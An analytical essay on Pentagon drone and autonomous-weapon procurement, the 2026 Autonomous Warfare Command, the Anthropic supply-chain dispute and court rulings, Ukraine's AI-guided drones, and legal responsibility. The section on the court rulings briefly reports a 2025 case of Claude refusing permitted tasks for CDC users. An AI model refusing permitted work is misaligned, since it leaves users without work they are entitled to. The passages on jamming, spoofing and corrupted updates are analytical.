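According to press accounts, the Pentagon had received hundreds by then. It kept many details secret, so there is no exact public count. Even if "hundreds" meant 999 and "thousands" meant only 2,000, Replicator delivered less than half of what Hicks had promised.

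Two years is still very fast by the Pentagon's standards, but the comparison with 91 months overstates Replicator's speed because one of its first choices, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, had already been developed. Replicator mainly tested how quickly the Pentagon could choose, pay for and manufacture such weapons. Its shortfall suggests that removing paperwork isn't enough if factories can't produce the drones or there isn't enough money to order them.

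The number delivered is also a poor measure of military value, since a thousand drones that can't communicate through jamming may be worth less than a hundred that can. Replicator still missed the numerical target that Hicks set.

### The 2026 reorganisation

The Pentagon next tried putting more of its drone programmes under one manager. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A portfolio manager oversees a group of related programmes and can, in principle, move effort from one that is failing to one that works.

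New rules for writing software followed on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that encourages programmers to use AI and to reuse code across the department. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Each project must keep a record of the models and versions it used. Using AI and reusing code may save a lot of programming time, but if AI triples the amount of code and the number of reviewers stays the same, the code will be held up in review.

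Hegseth announced the largest change on 30 September, a new four-star headquarters called Autonomous Warfare Command. He wants it to expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). His point is very close to Ilachinski's first gap.

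The United States has 11 combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or for a particular purpose. They mostly use equipment that the Army, Navy and other services buy. Hegseth wants the new command to also have "service-like authorities". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, these would mean control over people, money and how the command buys equipment. Special Operations Command is a precedent, having had its own budget and buying powers since the late 1980s.

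The attraction is that the people who need a drone could order it directly. Traditionally, they have to persuade a service to buy it, and the service has to find the money alongside its ships or aircraft. A service that has spent decades buying crewed fighters may be slow to move money from them to drones. Hegseth argued that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures" because civilian leaders can only provide direction and urgency.

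But the services already have autonomy programmes, including drones that will fly beside crewed fighters, and the announcement left open how the command would work with them. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component command. The reorganisation will add an approval step if a drone programme then needs consent from both its service and the new headquarters.

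Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command. Their 30 November memo sets deadlines of 31 December 2026 for conferring with Congress about the command's powers and 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo's target for initial operational capability is 1 October 2027.

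Here, "initial operational capability" means a working headquarters, so a target of one year isn't comparable with 91 months for a weapon. Even that target depends on Congress. A Senate committee had approved a proposal for such a command before Hegseth's speech, but the full Senate and the House still had to agree. If Congress doesn't pass a law, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Those authorities might be enough for a planning staff, but he can't delegate powers that only Congress can grant.

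Another obstacle is funding. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. Although the command is intended to avoid slow procurement, it must still wait for Congress to approve its funding, as every other programme does.

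### Dependence on Anthropic

Buying AI from companies is faster than developing it inside the government, but it gives those companies some influence over what the Pentagon can do. The 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented example. Much of what follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

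American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

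In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Anthropic did not consider Claude safe for either use, given how it had been trained and tested. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

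Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

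Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than this suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the Pentagon did not want AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about who should be able to rule out a lawful use in advance. Hegseth thought only the government should, while Anthropic wanted to set limits on a product whose faults it knew best.

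Michael argued that Anthropic wanted more than a limit. He said its leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael described the arrangement accurately, his objection was reasonable, because a commander in the middle of an attack would hardly have time to call a company and wait for an answer.

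Anthropic's argument about reliability was hard to settle because the Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing excluded generative AI. The company could say that Claude wasn't ready, and the Pentagon could say that this was for the military to judge, but neither could point to an agreed standard that Claude had passed or failed.

### The two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Lin struck down one designation and the wider ban on contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here".

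On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

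The rulings also differ in how they treat the technical question of whether a supplier can make its model fail when the military needs it, which matters to any military buying commercial AI. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found this baseless. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the government no longer disputed this.

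Katsas was concerned about what the company does before delivery. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users, and he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Lin describes one case of refusals, in 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

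Both judges are partly right. Anthropic can't interfere with a model that is already in use, but it trains every replacement. According to Lin's order, engineers can't update Claude like conventional software and have to train a new model instead. The Pentagon therefore depends on the supplier's choices at each upgrade, and upgrading more often to keep pace with the market makes it depend on them more often.

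The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. They would probably notice if a model refused every targeting task, but a rare refusal is much harder to find. If a model refused one valid request in 1,000, testers would have about a 74% chance of seeing no refusals in 299 trials.

Replacing Anthropic with another company wouldn't remove this problem. At the oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier inherently than any other black-box model. The Pentagon could reduce its dependence by keeping several suppliers and old versions it has tested. It could also use models whose weights it controls, though it would need data and staff to retrain them.

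Joel Thayer defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He argues that military operations become uncertain when they depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the company a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk that label.

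The ruling could therefore make the first gap worse. Ilachinski's first recommendation was a dialogue between commercial developers and the Pentagon, and a company may be less willing to openly discuss its model's weaknesses if it could lose most of its government business by doing so. But the Pentagon's contracts are valuable and other companies have accepted its terms, so this deterrent may be weak.

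Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

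### Whether faster buying is worth the risk

Critics of faster procurement worry that testing will suffer. A one-year deadline leaves little time for ten months of trials, and the Pentagon has halved its independent test office. Replicator's target for the number of drones delivered also gives officials a reason to accept drones that aren't ready.

But delay also gets people killed. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 trucks built to withstand mines. The Pentagon didn't make such vehicles a priority until 2007, and until then roadside bombs kept killing troops in less protected vehicles. Ukraine turned to cheap drones because it was short of conventional weapons. The Korea Times gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. An army that waited 91 months for drones would have fought most of the war without them.

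Neither example settles whether militaries should buy autonomous weapons quickly. A badly designed armoured truck mostly endangers the people inside it, while a weapon that selects its own targets can also kill bystanders who never accepted the risk. Most of Ukraine's drones have had human pilots, so their success is better evidence for buying drones quickly than for letting them choose targets.

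A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a force will use a weapon $N$ times. Without further testing, a share $p_0$ of the attacks would hit the wrong target, and testing and repairs would cut this to $p_1$. Each wrong attack kills $k$ people on average. If testing takes $m$ months and each month without the weapon costs $d$ lives, testing saves more lives than it costs when

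$$N(p_0 - p_1)\,k > d\,m$$

If a force will use a weapon in 10,000 attacks, each error kills two people, and testing cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, testing prevents 100 deaths. A six-month delay for testing, at ten deaths a month, leads to 60 deaths, so the force should wait. If it will use the weapon only 2,000 times, testing prevents 20 deaths, and on these numbers the force should not wait.

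The calculation counts every death equally, but a government may give more weight to its own soldiers' deaths, and the law gives civilians special protection. It is also hard to use in advance because nobody knows $p_0$ before testing, so officials who skip the tests to save time can't know whether they chose correctly. A short first round of trials is therefore very valuable even in an emergency, since it would at least reveal a weapon that is wrong one time in ten.

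Ten months of trials make up only about a ninth of a 91-month procurement, so testing isn't the main reason it takes so long. The Pentagon could save far more time by shortening the wait for requirements, budgets and approvals, and these delays don't make a weapon any safer.

The Pentagon can also buy the parts of a weapon on different schedules. An army that urgently needs drones could field them as soon as they fly reliably, with a person choosing each target, and add target-selection software after that software passes its trials. Troops would get most of the benefit early, except where jamming cuts the link to the operator. This works only if engineers design the drone from the start to accept new software, and if the contract lets the Pentagon install software from companies other than the drone's manufacturer.

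## Designing weapons and concepts of operation together

Engineers can design a drone to accept new software later only if they know roughly what that software will have to do. That depends on who will control the drone, with what, and for which missions. Militaries call a description of these plans a concept of operations. The other half of Ilachinski's fourth gap is that the people who write these descriptions work separately from the people who design the drones.

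### Plans that inherit a crew's limits

Ilachinski argues that militaries usually fit uncrewed vehicles into plans written for crewed ones, and so keep human limits that the vehicles don't have. Suppose an air force uses four crewed aircraft to look for missile launchers in a valley. They return after a few hours because the pilots get tired, and they avoid the strongest air defences to protect the pilots. If the air force replaces them with four drones and changes nothing else, the drones will also return early and avoid the defences. Planners who started from what drones can do might keep 30 small ones over the valley all day and expect to lose ten.

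Some of the old limits are worth keeping, though. Sending only two aircraft at a time also gives the approving officer a chance to check each target before approving it. Before planners drop a limit because no pilot needs it, they should find out whether anyone else relies on it.

The separation also causes trouble for designers. The Pentagon working group on testing found no clear, consistent requirements for autonomous systems, particularly about concepts of operation, surroundings and communications. An engineer who doesn't know whether a drone will have a radio link can't tell how much it must do alone. The Pentagon had by then accepted the general point in its "Third Offset" strategy, announced in 2014, which Ilachinski's October 2017 paper describes as a plan to rethink technology and concepts of operation together.

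### What planners have to settle

For a drone that hunts missile launchers, a concept of operations might begin like this:

| Question | One possible answer | What the design then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | An officer assigns an area and a type of vehicle | Software that recognises the type and keeps to the area |
| Command | One operator supervises six drones | Enough autonomy to leave each drone alone for minutes at a time |
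| Communications | The drone transmits only when it finds something | A processor that can analyse video on board |
| Recovery | The drone lands on a road behind the front | Landing gear and fuel for the return flight |
| Maintenance | Two soldiers look after 12 drones from a truck | Parts they can swap without special tools |
| Lost link | The drone circles for ten minutes, then flies home | Navigation that works without satellite signals |

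Changing one answer often changes several parts of the design. Suppose the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour for six hours and the valley is 200 kilometres away. If it has to come back, it spends four hours travelling and has two left to search. If the force is willing to lose it, it can search for four hours, and the engineers can leave out the landing gear. But a one-way drone is lost even if it finds nothing, so the force will want a cheaper one. A cheaper camera makes launchers harder to recognise, and the officer may then have to assign a smaller area or confirm each target herself.

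The rule for what a drone does when it loses its link to its operator has the largest effect. A drone that always flies home is fairly safe for bystanders, but an enemy can turn back a whole raid with a jammer. A drone that continues towards a target its operator has already chosen needs a seeker that can follow that target. A drone that looks for a new target becomes an autonomous weapon. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 ruled out this last behaviour for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, so the planners' choice of rule can change a weapon's legal class as well as its hardware.

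Planners are therefore waiting to learn what the drone can do, while engineers are waiting to learn what the plan requires. Both need a cheap way to try out combinations of designs and plans before anyone builds the drone.

### Using wargames to find tactics

Ilachinski proposed using wargames to design weapons and concepts of operation together. In such a game, a Blue team might plan a raid with 20 imaginary drones that fly home when they lose their link. A Red team buys jammers, an umpire rules that the link has failed, and all 20 drones turn back. Blue's players then ask for drones that can continue to a target chosen before launch. Engineers estimate the cost of the extra seeker, and the teams play again with 15 of the more expensive drones, which Red might try to counter with decoys.

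He also wanted games that draw on experience with systems already in service, look for ways to counter an enemy's autonomous weapons, and help train operators, for example to judge when to trust a machine. He thought the games could produce a more unified understanding of these systems if all the services took part. That condition is sensible, since an Air Force drone may have to fly past Army air defences whose crews are unfamiliar with it.

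However, a wargame's usefulness is limited by its rules. If the umpire rolls a separate die for each drone, the players will never discover that one countermeasure could stop every drone. The Red team needs the freedom to look for such a countermeasure, and an engineer has to judge whether it would work.

### Many cheap vehicles or a few complex ones

Ilachinski left open whether a force should buy large numbers of simple, disposable vehicles or a few complex ones. As with the 50-drone swarm described earlier, much depends on whether the vehicles fail independently. If they do, and each of $n$ vehicles has a chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

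$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 12% chance each, 20 vehicles succeed at least once with a probability of 92%. Now suppose that 30% of the time a shared software fault or an enemy countermeasure defeats all of them. If $q$ is the chance of such a shared failure, the formula becomes

$$(1-q)\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

and the probability falls to about 65%. Buying more vehicles helps less and less:

| Vehicles | Independent failures only | With a 30% chance of shared failure |
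|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 33% |
| 10 | 72% | 51% |
| 20 | 92% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | just under 70% |
| 100 | almost 100% | just under 70% |

Adding more vehicles never raises the probability above 70%. If one complex vehicle with an 80% chance of success cost as much as 20 cheap ones, the cheap ones would be the better purchase in the middle column but the worse one in the last.

Variety helps more than numbers here. Suppose the force buys ten vehicles of one type and ten of another, with different software and sensors, so that a countermeasure to one type does nothing to the other. Each group of ten succeeds about 51% of the time, and at least one group succeeds about 76% of the time, which is better than 100 identical vehicles would do. But the force has to pay for two production lines, two sets of spare parts and more training, and the variety doesn't help if both types use cameras and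 the valley fills with fog.

The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a bridge or a command post that has to be hit that day. In a long campaign against supply trucks, the average number of hits matters more. Twenty vehicles would hit an average of 2.4 trucks per raid without shared failures and about 1.7 with them, which is a drop but not a disastrous one. Swarms can also do some jobs that no single vehicle can. Ilachinski's examples of new uses for them include a surveillance network that closes its own gaps when it loses members, and a jammer spread across many vehicles.

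### How jamming led to terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested these choices more thoroughly than any wargame. Its most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. According to The Gaze, Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, and jamming has cut the pilots' links to thousands of them, making them crash early.

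The link is weakest near the target, where the pilot needs it most. Radio power falls with the square of distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as his own transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. At 500 metres from the truck, the jammer's signal is about 360 times as strong as the pilot's. Real antennas and frequencies change the numbers but not the pattern. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover those last 500 metres. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 200 metres in that time, so a drone that kept flying straight would miss.

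Terminal guidance covers this gap. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. Software on the drone then follows the target from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. According to UNITED24 Media, this phase covers the last several hundred metres. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without the extra guidance.

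Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar remedy for jammed satellite navigation, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). The drone's camera picks out roads, rivers and other landmarks, and software locates the drone by comparing them with stored satellite images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* also describes drones that navigate by landmarks.

Both sides could solve the problem without AI. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines with fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin glass cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control until impact, but the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. The choice between cable and software therefore depends on the concept of operations, which determines how far the drone must fly and whether a person has to control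 the last few seconds.

### What the person still decides

Like the Bumblebee, drones with ordinary terminal guidance are semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the final stretch, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

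Ukraine therefore began by using AI in the way Ilachinski criticised, automating one part of a plan built around a human pilot. The result was still very useful, which suggests that fitting autonomy into existing plans can be a good first step.

The use of the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a two-metre wingspan, is closer to a new concept of operation. *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (Axe, 2026) describes Hornets hunting supply trucks as far as 100 miles from the front. Janes (2026), citing a single defence source, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance.

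It's harder to tell whether the operator or the software selects the truck. Janes describes a tracking system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement" of targets. In StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026), which describes Ukraine's AI drones more generally, an operator confirms which of the targets found by the software are real. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator guides a drone to an area and, if contact is lost, the drone searches for the target and identifies it alone. A Hornet used that way would be an autonomous weapon. The same expert opposed complete autonomy because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

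### How reliable the reported hit rates are

An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV drone units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. He predicted that drones with AI would hit their targets about 80% of the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as ordinary ones. That is possible for beginners, whose hit rate would rise from 10% to 30% or 40%, but not for pilots who already hit half the time, since their rate would have to reach at least 150%. The article also reported an estimate by the analyst Kateryna Bondar that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%, and called this easily a twelvefold increase in killing power. But the figures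 imply a total of about two million drones both before and after, so if half of them became three or four times as accurate, total hits would rise by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, tested drones from seven companies in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target at least twice in up to three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

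Three attempts are too few to measure a hit rate. If a drone hits with probability $h$, its chance of passing is

$$3h^2 - 2h^3$$

A drone that hits half the time therefore passes half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time. Six passes out of seven would be unlikely if every drone were only 50% accurate, so the drones were probably more accurate than that on average. We can't tell from the result which companies were lucky. The test also didn't include anyone shooting at the drones or hiding the vehicle among decoys.

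The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes this as a rise in strikes. Both are counts, so the increase could have come from using ten times as many of these drones, without any improvement in accuracy. The ministry also has a reason to report good results, because it buys the drones and promotes the companies that make them. There is fairly strong evidence that terminal guidance helps against jamming and that its use has grown quickly, but nobody has published a reliable hit rate from combat.

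### Costs, adaptation and failures

Cheap terminal guidance is worth buying even if it raises a drone's hit rate only slightly. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module that reportedly costs about $50. If a $500 drone hits 20% of the time, each hit costs $500 / 0.2 = $2,500. If adding the module triples the hit rate to 60%, each hit costs about $920. The module would break even at a hit rate of 22%. With cheap software of this kind, militaries face less of a tradeoff between many simple vehicles and a few capable ones, because a disposable drone can now have some of the abilities of an expensive missile.

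It also took time, even in a country at war. Axe reports that Ukrainian developers took up AI drones in 2023. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), he writes that short-range FPV drones with AI came into large-scale use in 2025 and mid-range ones in 2026. He recalls a Slovak volunteer, Jakub Jajcay, who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned by how easily the enemy jammed its drones. A force can lose many drones in two or three years, though that is much shorter than the 91 months in Ilachinski's report.

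In an undated Euromaidan Press article, a Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled to track a vehicle on uneven ground. The 2026 trials used a moving vehicle, so the tracking may have improved since. Even a better tracker follows whatever the pilot marks, and software that finds trucks without a pilot can make any of the recognition errors described earlier.

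An enemy's adaptation can turn one weakness into a failure of the whole force. Suppose the enemy finds a countermeasure seven weeks after each software update and engineers take three weeks to respond. The drones are then useless for three weeks in every ten, which is the 30% shared failure in the earlier example. Success can't exceed 70%, however many drones are added. If engineers respond in one week, the drones are useless for one week in eight, so the ceiling rises to 87.5%, and 20 drones succeed about 81% of the time.

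Designers can make quick responses easier. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes new modular FPV drones whose frequencies and parts units can change as conditions at the front change. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones and that the armed forces use over 70 AI and machine-vision systems to strike targets. One countermeasure is unlikely to defeat them all, although so many systems must be a burden for the people who repair them and train the crews.

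Russia adapts as well. Militarnyi's *Researchers: Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate during 2026, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite technology. A Ukrainian unit that relied on jamming those bombs would have had to change its plan.

Ukraine's experience is a weaker guide to other kinds of weapon. Most of its attack drones are cheap and fly one way, so planners hardly have to consider recovery or long-term maintenance. They would have to plan for both with an uncrewed warship that operates for months and then returns.

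### Less radio, more software

Autonomy makes a weapon less vulnerable to jamming, but Ilachinski points out that it can also make the weapon more vulnerable to hacking. An enemy who gets into the software might take control of the weapon or alter its behaviour, and hidden malicious code may be harder to find in a more autonomous system.

A jammer affects the drones within its range, and their operators notice at once, whereas a corrupted software update can affect every drone that receives it and may go unnoticed until the drones malfunction. An attacker might also tamper with the images used to train the recognition software, or with the stored maps that replace satellite navigation. A 300-metre error in the maps would put the drone 300 metres off course.

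Ilachinski's main example is the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011. The Iranian government announced that its cyber warfare unit had brought the aircraft down, but it would have had a reason to claim this even if the drone had simply malfunctioned. His other example is a virus that recorded keystrokes on the computers used to control drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. That virus infected computers on the ground, so it mostly shows that remotely piloted aircraft can be vulnerable too. Neither case establishes that autonomy makes hacking more likely, and Ilachinski offers them only as hints of what future incidents might look like.

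A predictable response to a lost link can be a weakness. If an enemy knows that a drone flies home when its link fails, they can jam the link and then broadcast false satellite signals to send the drone towards the wrong place. Checking the satellite position against landmarks seen by the drone's camera would make this harder, provided that nobody has altered the stored images of those landmarks.

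Frequent updates are valuable against an adapting enemy, but each one gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the software. If one update in 1,000 were corrupted, a force that updated its drones once a year would have a 0.1% chance of installing a bad one in any given year. With weekly updates, the chance would be about 5%. Engineers can require each update to carry a digital signature, which lets the drone reject files from anyone who lacks the right key. They can also keep the previous version on board in case the new one is bad. Planners have to decide who holds the keys, who may load software near the front, and whether to update every drone at once or try the new version on a few first.

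## Law, responsibility and policy on the use of force

A concept of operations also has to keep attacks within the law. The law of armed conflict, often called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons even though no treaty deals with them specifically. Three of its rules matter most when a force decides what to attack:

- distinction: attackers may aim only at military targets, such as soldiers and missile launchers, and never at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting or at soldiers who have surrendered
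- proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate
- precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Legal duties on the use of force fall on people and states, not on weapons, so if a drone picks its own targets, somebody still has to make sure that its attacks comply with the law.

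### What a commander can judge in advance

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for missile launchers for four hours without a radio link. She has to make each legal judgement before launch or leave it to the software:

| Judgement | What she can settle before launch | What may change during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object a launcher? | The types of vehicle to attack and the error rate she will accept | Snow or decoys make recognition less reliable |
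| Is it still a lawful target? | Intelligence on who uses the valley | The launcher's crew surrenders |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | The value of a launcher and the usual traffic nearby | A bus stops beside the launcher |
| Can she reduce the harm? | A smaller warhead or a night flight | A safer moment to strike comes a minute later |

Software can handle distinction well in some settings. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for CNA, Lewis (2018) writes that a machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, because the two move so differently. It would have much more trouble telling an insurgent without a uniform from a local man who carries a gun to defend himself. Lewis concludes that a force should certify a weapon only for settings where it can make the distinction. Lawyers are supposed to check this when they review a new weapon, before anyone uses it.

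Proportionality is harder to delegate because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A program might estimate how many people are within 50 metres of a launcher, but the launcher's value depends on the rest of the war. Destroying one that is about to fire at a city is worth more than destroying one that has run out of missiles. A commander can avoid delegating this comparison by setting a stricter rule that the machine can check, such as "do not strike if there is another vehicle within 100 metres". This rule would prevent some lawful attacks, and it wouldn't protect people the camera can't see, such as a family inside a house.

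Judgements made in advance also go out of date. If buses use the valley road at random times, one every two hours on average, the chance that at least one passes within $t$ hours is

$$1-e^{-t/2}$$

The chance that the road will not be clear is about 8% for a ten-minute mission and 86% for a four-hour one. A commander can therefore reasonably assume a clear road on the shorter mission but not on the longer one. This is a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to limit how long a weapon may search.

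The law doesn't set a maximum error rate, but Lewis describes two proposed standards. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a machine should be perfect at distinguishing civilians from combatants, because we can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis replies that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere have often killed civilians by mistake. He prefers the view of Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare weapons to medicines and bridges, which society accepts although they sometimes kill people. Under their standard, a machine has to pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would.

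This second standard is more realistic, but the result depends on whether a tester counts mistakes per attack or in total. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 4% of them hit civilians by mistake. A machine with a 2% error rate that is fast enough to carry out 300 attacks would make six such mistakes instead of four, so the people living there would be in more danger even though each attack is safer.

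### Who answers for a wrong attack

Sparrow and another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. If a drone attacks a bus, the programmer didn't foresee the attack, the commander didn't choose the target, and the machine can't be punished. They conclude that using such weapons is unethical.

Lewis replies that there is no gap in responsibility, because these weapons remain part of a chain of command. After a wrong attack, investigators would look at everyone from the operator upwards, as they already do when a cruise missile goes astray. The person who decided to use a faulty weapon is responsible if they could have anticipated the fault.

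Suppose the drone attacks the bus in snow. Any of four people might be to blame:

| Person | What they decided | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design and the training images | They knew the software failed in snow and hid it |
| Tester | Which conditions to try and what to report | They approved the drone for snow without testing it there |
| Commander | Where, when and against what to use it | They ignored a warning about snow |
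| Operator | When to launch and when to intervene | They saw the bus in time and did nothing |

In these cases, Lewis is right that ordinary procedures can find the person at fault. Assigning responsibility is harder when everybody does their job. Testers report honestly that the drone makes one error in 1,000 attacks, the commander uses it as intended, and on its 600th attack it hits a bus.

Whoever approves an autonomous weapon can anticipate its error rate, even if they can't anticipate a particular error, so they can be required to defend accepting that rate. After one accident, a similar one is easier to foresee, so a commander who changes nothing has less of an excuse.

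However, this is accountability for a policy and may not lead to a criminal conviction. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. Command responsibility, in the criminal-law sense, doesn't fill the gap either. It makes commanders guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so its commander can be guilty only because of her own orders.

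When a guided bomb goes astray because of a broken fin, there may also be nobody to hold responsible, so autonomy doesn't create this problem. But autonomy probably makes it larger, because the less predictable a weapon is, the more of its errors nobody could have anticipated. When many people are involved, it is also easy to blame the wrong one. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer who had mostly done what the Army trained its crews to do.

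Lewis also limits his reply to "narrow" AI, which does specific tasks. He accepts that there might be a gap if machines could reason as broadly as people, but he thought such machines were far off, if possible at all. Even then, the law would hold states responsible for what their armed forces do. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the United Nations holds that people and states can't transfer responsibility to a machine. A state can pay compensation even when no individual is guilty, although victims may have no practical way to make it pay.

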